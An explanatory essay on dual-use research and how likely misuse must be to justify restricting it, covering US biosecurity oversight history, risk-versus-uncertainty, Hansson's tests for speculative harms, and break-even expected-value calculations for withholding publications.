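# How likely must misuse be to justify restricting research?

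## What is dual-use research, and how can it be restricted?

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but its results could also help someone cause harm. Work on how a virus evades immunity may lead to a better vaccine, and it may also help someone defeat the existing one. Scientists, funders, journals and governments disagree about when the risk of harm justifies restricting such work. Most of the recent dispute concerns the life sciences, and much of it is about how likely and how severe the harm must be before anyone may refuse to fund an experiment, stop it, or withhold its results from publication.

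American officials first used the phrase "dual use" in military policy, for results with both civilian and military applications, according to *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Nuclear physics was the classic case, and during the Cold War the United States and its NATO allies set up export controls to keep Western advances from the Soviet Union. In the life sciences, the contrast is now between beneficial and harmful purposes. Husbands (2014), in *Responsibilities or Requirements*, applies the phrase to research "undertaken for beneficial purposes" that somebody could deliberately use to cause harm. Misuse, in this sense, is the deliberate harmful use of a result by someone other than the researcher, who usually doesn't intend any harm.

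### Misuse and accident

A virus that escapes from a laboratory and a virus that somebody builds from a published paper could kill the same number of people. They still call for different evidence and different rules. The World Health Organization separates three kinds of risk, in a scheme that *Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists, adopts: accidental release or exposure, deliberate harm with material from a laboratory, and the sharing of information that makes it easier for others to do harm. (The information category includes readers who cause harm by accident, so the line isn't perfectly clean.)

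Estimates of the risk of laboratory accidents can start from recorded cases, though the records are surely incomplete. A National Academies study cites surveys that found 4,079 laboratory-acquired infections and 168 deaths between 1930 and 1978, and a later search that found 1,267 more infections and 22 deaths over roughly the next two decades. For misuse, the same study counts one serious incident in the United States, the anthrax letters of 2001. A single event is not enough to calculate a useful rate, so any estimate of misuse has to rely on judgements about what unknown people want and are able to do.

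The safeguards differ as well. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) maps deliberate attack and laboratory accident as separate pathways, and finds that some safeguards work on both while others work on only one. Accidents also have their own rules, such as the draft policy on laboratory safety in the *Request for Comment* (2026) from the NIH, the largest public funder of biomedical research. Arguments go wrong when they shift from one danger to the other. In the 2011 dispute over two bird-flu papers, the official objection to publication was misuse, but many critics thought the work was unsafe to do, a problem that withholding the papers' details would not fix.

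### How the American system began

Early in 2001, Australian researchers reported a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. The work could help control rodent plagues, and some readers valued what it added to the understanding of disease, but others saw a "roadmap" for terrorists. That autumn, someone mailed anthrax to US senators and journalists, infecting twenty-two people and killing five (Evans, 2015, *Dual-use decision making*). The letters made bioterrorism a public worry, and scientists and politicians began to ask what an attacker might find in journals, although anthrax was a long-known pathogen and there was no evidence from the letters that anyone had exploited a published article.

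Journal editors addressed the problem early. The National Academy of Sciences held a workshop on it in Washington on 9 January 2003, and a group of editors, scientists and officials met separately the next day. In February the group's 32 members, including the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, signed the *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). One member, Ariella Rosengard, had led a smallpox study that drew the same "roadmap" complaint as the mousepox paper. The group held that some information "presents enough risk of use by terrorists that it should not be published", but admitted that it could not capture that information "with lists or definitions". It said that an editor who concludes that a paper's potential harm outweighs its potential benefit to society should have the paper modified or decline to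 publish it.

That rule requires balancing, but the editors didn't specify how to weigh the two sides or how likely harm had to be. In 2017 the National Academies still found no agreed guidelines for deciding when the rule applies. Hagmann reported in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that some people saw the statement as an attempt to pre-empt heavy-handed government regulation.

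A committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink proposed a fuller plan in the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report. The committee identified seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as work that would make an infectious agent more lethal or a vaccine useless, and recommended that they require approval from local biosafety committees. It wanted government to stay out of scientific publishing and trust scientists and journals to screen their own papers, partly for practical reasons. Biological knowledge had already spread around the world, so rules that bound only American researchers would achieve little. Researchers have also often described their work at meetings and to colleagues by the time a manuscript reaches a journal, so the committee emphasized review at the start of a project.

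The committee also asked for a national advisory board. The US health secretary chartered the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in March 2004, and it first met on 30 June 2005, according to Shea's analysis for Congress, *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (2007). The board has up to 25 voting members, and its charter, on the NIH's page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, gives it an advisory role. In 2005 the board unanimously supported publication of a paper on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, but Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote that he would have published it even if the board had objected, unless the government had classified it.

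From 2005 to 2012 the board reviewed six manuscripts. Some people take this small number to mean that there is no great problem, and others that dangerous papers go unnoticed. The number isn't enough to show which view is right, because nobody collects figures across journals on how many papers editors reject or alter for security reasons.

### A label that fits almost everything

Almost all research in the life sciences could count as dual-use, so the board coined a narrower term, dual-use research of concern (DURC), for the small part where people could reasonably foresee the potential for misuse and where that misuse would pose a significant threat.

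Dual-use research also occurs outside biology. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, gives the example of brain imaging, which helps clinicians make diagnoses and might one day help interrogators violate a prisoner's privacy. The mere possibility of misuse is not enough to justify a restriction, because it would also justify restricting brain imaging, most of microbiology and a good deal of chemistry, which hardly anyone accepts. Nor does it help a reviewer choose which project to stop, since nearly every project could be misused. The case for a restriction needs a further premise about how likely the misuse is, how bad it would be, or what the research is worth.

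Douglas defines a dual-use problem as one that exists only when the risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether it is permissible for an agent to go ahead. Knowledge that merely has both good and bad uses doesn't qualify. The agent can be a scientist, editor, funder or government, and the choice can be about creating knowledge or spreading it.

Shea points out that if dual-use research is defined so broadly that it covers a great many proposals, local reviewers may give each one only a cursory look. A narrow definition leaves them time to read each one carefully, but it misses dangerous work that falls outside it.

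### From experiment to harm

Four things have to happen between an experiment and a disaster. The work has to yield a dangerous result. Someone has to want to misuse it. That person has to be able to. And the defences, from police work to vaccines, have to fail. Write R, W, A and F for these events, and the probability of harm by this route is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(R) \times P(W \mid R) \times P(A \mid R, W) \times P(F \mid R, W, A)$$

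where each term is the chance of one event given that the earlier ones have happened. Evans describes the general method: estimate each conditional probability on the path from research to use, multiply them, and weight the product by the size of the harm.

Suppose a hypothetical project has a one-in-two chance of producing a dangerous result, a one-in-ten chance that someone then wants to misuse it, a one-in-ten chance that this person is capable of doing so, and a one-in-five chance that defences fail. Multiplied together, these give a one-in-a-thousand chance of a successful attack. A virologist who puts "the risk" at a half and a security analyst who puts it at a thousandth may agree on all four probabilities, because the virologist means the chance of a dangerous result and the analyst means the chance of a successful attack. Many disputes about dual-use research are like this, so the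 first thing to ask about any claim of risk is which probability it refers to.

The number of potential attackers also matters, because the total risk can be too high to ignore even when no particular person is likely to succeed. If a thousand people each had an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 9.5%. *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) treats an attack as a series of steps that each actor must pass, and compares the threat from many poorly equipped actors with the threat from a few powerful ones.

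Publication mainly affects people's ability to misuse research. The relevant risk is the marginal risk, which is the risk a paper adds to what people could already do without it. A frightening paper adds almost no risk if it only repeats information available in any library.

New evidence about defences can change whether a restriction seems justified. In 2013, researchers in California found what they took to be a new strain of the bacterium that causes botulism, and withheld its genetic details because they knew of no antidote. This was reasonable given what they knew, but later work showed that existing antitoxins were effective against the strain.

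The benefits of research also depend on a series of steps, which people tend to forget. Evans traces the route from a laboratory finding to a vaccinated population through testing, manufacture, distribution and public health campaigns, any of which can fail. A reviewer who discounts the risk of misuse for every obstacle an attacker faces, but assumes the research will lead to a finished vaccine, biases the comparison toward the research.

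The product is still hard to calculate. *Taking Stock of Security Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology* includes the objection that dual-use harm does not follow a simple causal chain, because so many intervening factors have unknown or even unknowable effects. Evans adds that people and institutions help or hinder at every step, so the steps are not like rolls of dice, and that whoever makes the estimate tends to overweight the benefits closest to them, such as a scientist's own pleasure in the work. These objections seem right about precise figures, but laying out the chain is still useful because anyone who calls research too dangerous then has to say where the danger lies.

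### The restrictions, from mildest to strictest

"Restricting research" covers anything from a worried phone call to a court order. In rough order of severity:

1. Advice. A board, funder or official states a concern and the researcher or editor decides what to do. With the 1918 influenza paper, the NSABB asked for an accompanying editorial on biosecurity, and *Science* ran one.
2. Review. An institution or agency has to examine the work before it starts or before it appears, and may attach conditions.
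3. Delay. In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* held back a mathematical model of an attack on the milk supply after a US health official objected. Representatives of the journal and of the National Academy of Sciences met government representatives to discuss the concerns, and the academy's council then chose to publish the paper as originally accepted, with a commentary.
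4. Redaction. The journal publishes the finding and withholds the details that a reader would need to reproduce it.
5. Limited access. Only approved people see the full details. Classification is the strictest version. Export controls are a leakier one, since researchers can take unclassified results outside one of the two main sets of US rules simply by publishing them.
6. Refusal of funding. The US government took this course in July 2026 with some gain-of-function research (work that gives an organism new or stronger properties), as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. It binds only those who need the money. Batalis notes that most American oversight works through federal grants and so leaves gaps for everyone else.
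7. A ban on the work, whoever pays for it.
8. A legal ban on publication. Lawyers call a government order that forbids publication in advance a prior restraint.

The order follows how much compulsion each measure involves, but harm to science need not increase in the same order. A year's delay may hurt a young researcher more than a refused grant hurts a large laboratory. Refusing funds or banning the work prevents the dangerous result from existing, while redaction and limited access are meant to keep the wrong people from being able to use it. Other safeguards don't restrict research. Batalis suggests better disease surveillance and better methods of tracing a pathogen to its source, partly because would-be attackers may give up if they expect to fail or be caught. So even when a fear of misuse is well founded, restricting the research may not be the best way to reduce the risk.

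### The case for openness

Redaction and limited access conflict with the first principle of the 2003 statement, that papers must include enough detail for others to reproduce the work. Without independent checks, errors go uncorrected and weaken any biodefence programme built on them. The editors added that society will need research in the same fields that cause concern in order to defend itself. Philip Campbell, then editor of *Nature*, told the National Academies that his journal had decided in 2012, as a general policy, against redacting key findings or sending them only to selected readers. He asked who would hold the data, who would choose the readers, and how a university could keep the data confidential. He also warned that uncertainty over publication and credit might deter young scientists from entering the field. The NSABB itself held that any restriction on communication should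 be "the rare exception rather than the rule", and American universities quoted this back with approval in a letter published by the Association of American Universities, AAU (2008).

Scientific freedom is a separate argument, and people often stretch it too far. Douglas distinguishes the view that outsiders should leave scientists wide freedom to choose their work from the view that scientists may ignore how others will use it, and someone can accept the first but reject the second. Douglas argues that we expect a firm that sells cleaning chemicals to think about buyers who would use them to make illicit drugs, and that knowledge is also a tool with good and bad uses. Even if freedom from censorship settles what a government is allowed to do, scientists still have to decide whether to publish.

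## What makes a feared harm speculative?

Scientists who publish a worrying result often say the feared misuse is speculative. They may mean that it is improbable, that nobody knows how probable it is, that nobody has shown how it could happen, or that it is far in the future. Each claim calls for a different reply.

A harm can be improbable even though people understand it well. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, quotes a 1985 estimate for the worst reactor meltdown that analysts normally considered: 50,000 deaths, with a probability of one in 100 million per reactor per year. If the estimate is sound, the reply is to weigh it, and this accident adds an expected 0.0005 deaths per reactor-year. (How much weight tiny chances of disaster deserve is a separate dispute.)

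Hansson's example of an unknown probability is an explorer entering an unexplored jungle. There are tigers and poisonous snakes, but any estimate of the chance of an attack is a guess. Treating that ignorance as a low probability would be a mistake. The explorer should try to learn more, or pack equipment that will help whether the snakes are rare or common.

Hansson (2020) points out in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* that studies have found no difference in autism between people who received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and people who didn't, and that no one has offered a plausible mechanism by which the vaccine could cause autism. Scientists can't rule out a connection with absolute certainty, but they also can't rule out that strawberry ice cream is connected to autism, or that the vaccine protects against it. It is right to ignore the claim that the vaccine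 causes autism in practice unless someone produces a correlation or a mechanism.

A harm may be close to certain even if it is far in the future. A pesticide that doesn't break down, for example, could build up for decades before it does any damage. It is reasonable to wait for better evidence if people could still prevent the damage after the first signs appear. Otherwise, the long delay doesn't justify waiting.

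People who fear that research will be misused can usually describe how an attacker might use a result, but not how likely an attack is. The term "speculative harm" is clearest when reserved for such cases, where someone has shown only that the harm is possible and there are no good grounds for estimating its probability. A harm with a well-founded probability of one in a million is improbable but not speculative.

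### Risk and uncertainty

Decision theorists have technical terms for this difference. In Luce and Raiffa's textbook definition, which Hansson quotes, people decide under *risk* when they know the probability of each outcome, as at a fair roulette wheel, and under *uncertainty* when the probabilities are completely unknown or don't even make sense. Later writers extended "uncertainty" to dangers nobody has thought of, such as an undiscovered poisonous species in the jungle. Hansson's *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005) describes still worse cases, in which people also don't know what their options are, which experts to rely on or how to value the outcomes.

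Hansson complains that risk analysts tend to act as if they were at a roulette table, where the odds are known, when they are really in a jungle. He calls this the "tuxedo syndrome". Suppose a plant has two safety valves, and each has a one-in-500 chance of failing in a given year. Multiplying those chances gives a one-in-250,000 chance that both fail, but only if the failures are independent, and one careless maintenance crew could disable both. People who estimate the chance of misuse can make the same mistake. If an attack takes money, skill and secrecy, the chance that a group has all three isn't the product of three separate chances, because a rich group can hire skilled people and pay for secrecy.

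Experts can also be wrong. Hansson imagines a panel that puts the chance of a new therapeutic microbe becoming virulent at one in 100 million. The chance that the panel has made a mistake may matter more to an official than the figure itself. Reviewers should therefore distinguish probabilities based on observed frequencies from those based on expert judgement.

Some statisticians reject the distinction. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, quotes O'Hagan and Oakley, who hold that probability is in principle the right way to express every form of uncertainty. On this view, the explorer should assign the tigers a probability. But Betz notes that most Bayesian statisticians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, seem to concede that without data there is no objective starting point. Stating a guess as a number usefully makes it easier to criticise, but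 doesn't make it better founded.

### From "possible" to "imminent"

Most people express likelihood in words, but these words have no agreed scale. The terms below are in a workable order, from weakest to strongest, though courts and agencies give some of them their own meanings.

| Word | What the speaker should be able to show | Example: a dam might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Nothing known rules it out | It is a dam, and dams can fail |
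| Plausible | There is a mechanism that makes sense | It stands on rock that water slowly dissolves |
| Credible | Some evidence suggests the mechanism is at work in this case | An inspector has found a leak at the base |
| Reasonably foreseeable | A competent person with this evidence would plan for the harm | Engineers know that leaks of this kind sometimes grow |
| Probable | Evidence gives reason to expect the harm with appreciable likelihood | The leak has grown every month, and similar dams have failed |
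| Imminent | The harm is probable and there is little time left to act | Muddy water is pouring out and the wall is moving |

The terms are not ordered strictly by rising probability. "Credible" partly describes the quality of the evidence, "reasonably foreseeable" describes what someone should have expected, and "imminent" adds timing. "Probable" need not mean more likely than not, since a one-in-five chance of an attack would be enough to plan around. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence, but Harris, in *Conceptualizing uncertainty*, finds a persistent ambiguity in what the two terms mean.

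"Possible" can also mean different things. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) distinguishes what is physically possible, meaning that it breaks no law of nature, from what is technically possible, meaning that people can build it. Betz calls a possibility "verified" only when someone has shown that it is consistent with existing knowledge. If nobody has refuted a frightening scenario, that may be because nobody has checked it.

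### Mere possibility arguments

Hansson uses the term *mere possibility argument* for an argument that draws a practical conclusion from the bare fact that something could happen. The negative version goes like this:

1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. So A should not happen.

The positive version recommends A because it can lead to something good. Critics of dual-use research often use the negative version ("this could help a terrorist"), and its defenders often use the positive one ("this could lead to a vaccine"). In the debate over nanotechnology, Hansson noticed that each side was fully aware of the uncertainty in the other's predictions but played down the uncertainty in its own.

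The mere possibility of harm is sometimes reason enough to stop. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him to stop because it could be loaded. He should put it down, even though there is no reason to think it is loaded. The case seems clear because he loses nothing by stopping and everyone knows how a loaded pistol kills. Research is rarely like that. Hansson compares the pistol with a proposal to stop work on tiny devices that would carry drugs to a target organ, because they might prove toxic after many years of use. That is possible, but they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

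The main problem with arguing from the mere possibility of harm is that anyone can produce an unlimited number of such arguments. For example, almost any action could conceivably start a quarrel that ends in war. Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody happens to have raised, and against choosing the ones that support a view one already holds. Both mistakes are more likely when passionate or well-funded campaigners are active on only one side of a question.

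### A case in five steps

Hansson's remedy is a five-step procedure, which an invented case can illustrate. Microbiologists discover that a common hospital test fails to detect one naturally occurring strain of a dangerous bacterium. Their paper would let manufacturers fix the test, but an attacker might also learn from it which strain to use so that an outbreak would go unnoticed for longer. A government official asks the journal not to publish it.

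The editor first looks for other harms that could follow from publishing the paper or withholding it. If the paper never appears, patients with the strain may go untreated, or an attacker may discover the flaw independently while hospitals know nothing about it. If the paper does appear, doctors may lose faith in the test and give antibiotics to people who don't need them. The official's worry is now one of several, and nobody knows yet which of them are well founded.

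Next comes scientific evaluation, which can refute some possibilities and turn others into estimates. Suppose that the bacterium infects 20,000 people a year, that the strain causes one infection in 200, and that patients whom the test misses are eight percentage points more likely to die. The expected number of extra deaths each year is

$$20{,}000 \times \frac{1}{200} \times 0.08 = 8.$$

The harm the official fears is harder to estimate. Specialists agree that an outbreak might take longer to notice, though doctors would eventually recognise it from the symptoms, and no one can say how likely an attack is. The eight deaths don't settle the matter, because an attack might kill many more. But we now have an estimate of the harm from suppression, and we still know only that publication could cause harm. Hansson words the next step so that nobody can use a mere possibility to cancel out evidence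 about probabilities.

That step consists of two symmetry tests. The *test of alternative effects* asks whether the same action could just as well have an opposite effect. Let B be the feared effect of publication and B′ an opposite effect. The objection to publishing fails if B′ is no less plausible than B and bringing about B′ is at least as urgent as avoiding B. (If the two are equally urgent, the symmetry test removes the objection but gives no reason to publish.) Here B is an attack that hospitals are slow to notice, and B′ is a repaired test that would catch such an attack sooner. If manufacturers can repair the test in a month, the case for suppression looks weak. If they need two years, an attacker has the advantage throughout, and the official has a decent argument for waiting that long.

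The *test of alternative causes* asks whether the feared effect could just as well happen without the action. Hansson applies it to the complaint that nanotechnology will widen the gap between rich and poor, which people could make about any useful new technology. The test also applies to hoped-for benefits. The hope of cheap desalination, for example, is no reason to favour nanotechnology, because biotechnology might also provide it. In the hospital case, the editor should ask whether a competent attacker could find the flaw without the paper, which is the question of marginal risk. If several hospitals have already publicly discussed puzzling false negatives, withholding the paper will achieve little.

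Hansson says the "no less plausible" condition also holds when nobody can tell which of two effects is more plausible. This is his answer to the possible objection that the condition reintroduces probability. Betz objects instead that symmetry arguments are "weak and preliminary" and that more elaborate reasoning will make them obsolete. His objection seems fair, because the tests are good at showing that a possibility shouldn't decide the matter yet but give little help in working out what should.

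An argument that survives both tests may still not be serious. In the fourth step, Hansson looks for novelty, effects without limits in space or time, and interference with complex systems in balance. Novelty matters because unknown dangers come mainly from new and untested things. Physicists have sometimes feared that a more powerful particle accelerator might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. They set the fear aside because particles with the same or higher energies already hit the planet from space. Unlimited effects matter because people can usually recover from a local and temporary harm, and complex systems matter because an ecosystem may never regain its balance after a major disturbance. A modified earthworm that would replace the common one has all three features. Hansson thinks refusing to release it would be reasonable even if scientists had answered every specific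 worry about it.

The hospital case scores low because the strain already exists in nature, it responds to treatment, and an outbreak would probably stay limited. A paper about an organism that has no natural counterpart and could spread through whole ecosystems would score high on all three counts. This is partly why mirror organisms (hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules) cause such alarm.

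The last step is *hypothetical retrospection*, in which the editor imagines looking back from several possible futures and asks in each whether the decision was right, given what people knew when they made it. This differs from trying to avoid regret. A factory owner may regret installing a fire alarm that never rings, but the decision was right because there could have been a fire. As a rule of thumb, the editor looks, for each option, for the future in which it would be hardest to defend.

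Publishing immediately is hardest to defend if an attack comes before manufacturers have repaired the test, since a month's delay would have led to less than one expected death. Never publishing is hardest to defend if someone traces eighty deaths over ten years to a flaw the journal knew about. The editor could instead warn manufacturers and hospitals now and publish in full on a fixed date. At worst, the warning would leak to an attacker, but many hospitals would by then be on their guard. So the third plan looks best, at least if the repair is quick.

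Sometimes there is no option that people could defend in every future. Hansson then advises choosing the one whose worst case is least unacceptable. If $u(a,f)$ is how unacceptable option $a$ looks from future $f$, the rule is to choose the $a$ that achieves

$$\min_a \max_f u(a,f).$$

Whoever judges the decision in each future has to consider the other futures that seemed possible when it was made. A disaster that nobody had reason to expect therefore counts for less against the decision, so the choice isn't simply a matter of avoiding the worst outcome.

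Hypothetical retrospection depends on imagining possible futures honestly. Most people can easily picture a terrorist attack and the public inquiry that follows, but have more trouble picturing patients who die because a paper was never published. An official whom the public would blame for the attack but not for those deaths is likely to imagine only futures in which suppressing the paper is easy to defend.

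### Turning an "if" into a "then"

Hansson's procedure starts from speculative fears, but Nordmann thinks ethicists should refuse to consider many of them in the first place. He objects to what he calls the "if and then" syndrome, in which a sentence starts with a technology that is at best conceivable and ends by treating its consequences as a problem that needs attention now. One of his examples is life extension. It is legitimate to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But when that argument is shortened, anyone who doubts that today's research will succeed becomes complicit in murder.

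Arguments about misuse can lose their conditions in the same way. "If a terrorist group could reproduce this experiment, it might cause an epidemic" easily becomes "this paper hands terrorists an epidemic". Some readers called the mousepox paper a "roadmap" for terrorists, which leaves open whether any terrorist wanted to follow it or could have.

Nordmann adds that ethical concern is limited, so concern about incredible futures leaves less for the present. He also objects to reversing the burden of proof. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that assuming artificial intelligence was impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann replied that not knowing whether something is impossible is not a sufficient reason to take it seriously.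 He is right about the logic, but AI has since advanced so far that Bostrom's request looks like ordinary prudence. A reader who followed Nordmann's sense of what was credible would have dismissed a possibility that deserved attention.

Nordmann makes exceptions. He accepts concern about global warming, because people first concluded that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it. He also accepts scrutiny of the visions behind research that already has funding. This second exception covers much dual-use research, where the experiment is usually real but the attacker is speculative.

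Hansson makes a similar complaint about neuroethics, the ethics of brain science and its medical uses. Ethicists have written at length about implants that read or control minds, although nobody seems to have proposed a credible way to build a harmless interface with more than a tiny fraction of the brain's activity. They have paid less attention to personality changes after treatment with implanted electrodes. Hansson considers this danger realistic, although it seems to be rare in current uses. Doctors have seen personality changes after other kinds of brain surgery, a record that mind reading lacks, so they have a reason to watch for these changes when they use electrodes on new parts of the brain.

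Caution can also stop people from finding out that a danger doesn't exist. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, might convert all the natural water on Earth and destroy life. Further work soon showed that polywater didn't exist. Hansson observes that if scientists had heeded the warning, they would not have tried to replicate the original experiments, and we might still not know that polywater isn't real.

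### The cost of waiting for proof

Polywater turned out to be harmless, but some feared harms are real, and proof may come only when they happen. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, notes that public policy often requires evidence of harm before legislators or administrators will act. If the fear is that someone will misuse a published paper, that evidence might be an attack, and by then it is too late to withhold the paper. Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn, in *Argument-based tools to account for uncertainty in policy analysis and decision support*, argue that decision-makers often have good reason to act before scientists know the probabilities, and can't wait until then. The precautionary principle is based on the same concern.

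Brey (2017) accepts that people who study an established technology can look at real products and their effects, while those who study an emerging one have only speculative data. But he sees one big advantage in starting early, because people can change a technology more easily before everyone depends on it. Ball, in *Predicting the traffic jam not the automobile*, suggests that we might have designed and regulated social media differently had we known its effects in advance. The trade-off between studying a technology early and late is known as the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people know too little about its effects to control it well, and by the time they know enough, it is hard to change. In a later paper, *A forensics of wishing*, Nordmann objects to treating the dilemma as a problem with a solution, because that assumes people can design the future as though it were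 a machine.

Roache (2008), in *Ethics, speculation, and values*, defends speculation more directly. Roache argues that if ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, scientific progress would have no ethical guidance, and some of the most important projects in ethics would be off limits. Roache adds that some very unlikely events would be so bad that preparing for them does the most good, and mentions a lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider for fear that it would destroy the Earth. Hansson replies that physicists could dismiss that fear, again because nature already produces such collisions. But somebody had to take the fear seriously enough to check. Checking took some physicists' time, whereas stopping the collider would have ended the project.

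A mere possibility of harm can be a good reason to look for evidence, which usually takes few resources and often settles the question. It is a much weaker reason to forbid an experiment or suppress a paper. Nordmann's warning about scarce attention still applies to the search for evidence, because nobody can investigate everything. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Speculating about technology in ethics* adds that the less people know about a technology, the more they have to make up. Hansson's signs of seriousness are useful for choosing what to investigate first.

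Looking for evidence can itself be dangerous, because sometimes the only way to learn whether a dangerous result is possible is to do the experiment that would produce it. Polywater is a poor guide to such cases, since a failed replication settled the matter without doing harm, but a successful one might have caused the disaster. The argument for pausing on thin evidence is stronger here, provided that researchers can use the pause to learn something by safer means.

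Restrictions can also do permanent harm. Patients can die while a journal withholds a paper, and precautions meant to be temporary can last for decades. In the early 1980s, many countries barred men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better blood tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but Hansson found in 2020 that many countries still had one. Politicians find it hard to lift a rule they introduced to protect the public. A restriction based on a speculative harm should therefore have an end date, so that renewing it requires new evidence.

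## How likely must a catastrophe be before it counts?

Suppose an editor has found enough evidence to estimate roughly how likely a paper is to help an attacker. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, weigh that danger as Evans described, by multiplying the probability of the bad outcome by how bad it would be, measured, for example, by the number of people it would kill. They admit that this is crude. On this view, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths is as bad as a one-in-ten chance of 10,000 deaths, because each amounts to 1,000 expected deaths.

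If that is right, how likely a catastrophe must be before it counts depends on how many people would die and what everyone would lose by preventing the catastrophe. Miller and Selgelid add that estimating the danger takes several professions. Biologists can best judge whether a project will produce something dangerous, security specialists whether anyone would turn it into a weapon, and public health experts how many people an attack would kill.

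### The break-even probability

Let B be the net benefit of publishing a paper, in lives saved, leaving misuse aside. Let H be the number of deaths in a catastrophe, and Δp the amount by which publication raises the probability of that catastrophe. An editor who wants the best expected result should withhold the paper when

$$\Delta p \times H > B, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \Delta p > \frac{B}{H}.$$

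The ratio B/H is the break-even probability. If the catastrophe would kill twice as many people, the editor should tolerate only half the probability. (American judges have used a similar formula for speech, discounting the gravity of an evil by its improbability.)

In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, Douglas considers a simple case in which a team is deciding whether to investigate if a flu virus could become able to spread through the air between people. The project has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5% chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000. Nobody else would do the work. The expected benefit is 2,500 lives, so the project would break even if the chance of an attack were 2,500 divided by 100,000, or 2.5%. The chance is twice that, so the team should not go ahead.

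A more realistic case has more steps. All the figures in this one are invented. Publishing a paper would save 100 lives, and the catastrophe people fear would kill 10 million, so the break-even probability is 1 in 100,000. There is a 0.5 chance that the paper's result holds up, and a 0.01 chance that a capable malicious actor exists. Without the paper, that actor would have a 1% chance of success. With it, if the result holds, the chance is 3%. The added probability is

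$$\Delta p = 0.5 \times 0.01 \times (0.03 - 0.01) = 0.0001,$$

or 1 in 10,000. That is ten times the break-even value. Publication would cost 1,000 expected lives to save 100, and the editor should withhold the paper.

Now suppose most of the information is already public, so the paper raises the actor's chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points. If nothing else changes, restricting the paper is no longer justified.

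| | Information mostly new | Information mostly public |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's chance of success without the paper | 1% | 1% |
| Actor's chance with the paper, if the result holds | 3% | 1.1% |
| Added probability of catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Expected extra deaths | 1,000 | 50 |
| Lives saved by publishing | 100 | 100 |
| Better choice | Withhold | Publish |

### Only the added risk counts

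The two columns describe the same pathogen, the same attacker and the same possible death toll. They differ only in marginal risk, which is easy to confuse with total risk. Even if the editor withholds the paper, there is a 0.01 × 0.01 chance of a successful attack, which amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. If the information is mostly public, publishing raises the total to 1,050. Someone who compares 1,050 deaths with 100 lives saved will want to suppress the paper, but suppressing it would prevent only 50 of those deaths. (Much of the argument about releasing AI models is about the same distinction.)

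Douglas points out that a scientist who goes ahead usually replaces "one gamble with another", since someone else might produce the same knowledge anyway. The benefits might also come from other work. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid 2016), an ethical analysis that the NIH commissioned, reports an argument by the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani that reviewers should credit a risky study only with the benefits it adds to those of safer approaches. If a safer study would save 90 of the 100 lives, B is 10, the break-even probability falls to 1 in a million, and the editor should withhold the paper even if most of it is already public.

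Some doubts about research apply equally to its benefits and its risks. Critics of the bird-flu experiments said that results in ferrets might not carry over to humans, so the benefits were doubtful. The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall replied that the risks were then doubtful too. Their argument holds if a paper can help vaccine makers or attackers only when its result is true. Doubt about the result then reduces the expected benefit and the expected harm by the same proportion, so it can't change which is greater.

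### When tiny probabilities take over

The break-even probability shrinks as the imagined catastrophe grows. With B still at 100 lives, a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people alive today would have a break-even probability of 1 in 80 million. If we also count the people who would never be born, and assume ten thousand trillion of them, it falls to 1 in 100 trillion. Nobody could show that a paper on an infectious disease adds less risk than that, so an editor who applied this threshold would have to suppress nearly all microbiology research.

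The same reasoning could justify publishing nearly all research, because a paper with a tiny chance of causing an extinction might also have a tiny chance of preventing one. The decision would then depend on the difference between two minute probabilities, neither of which anyone can estimate, so the argument would still rest on mere possibility despite using numbers.

One answer is to ignore any risk whose probability falls below some floor. Risk analysts call such risks *de minimis*, meaning too small to bother with. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a related view, discussed by Selgelid, that people should avoid actions that threaten catastrophe, but only if the catastrophe is sufficiently likely and not just a theoretical or extremely remote possibility. A floor is practical for an editor with limited time. Douglas suggests that scientists could follow a simple rule, such as treating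 the risk as zero unless there is "a clear and present risk of misuse", and save the full calculation for hard cases.

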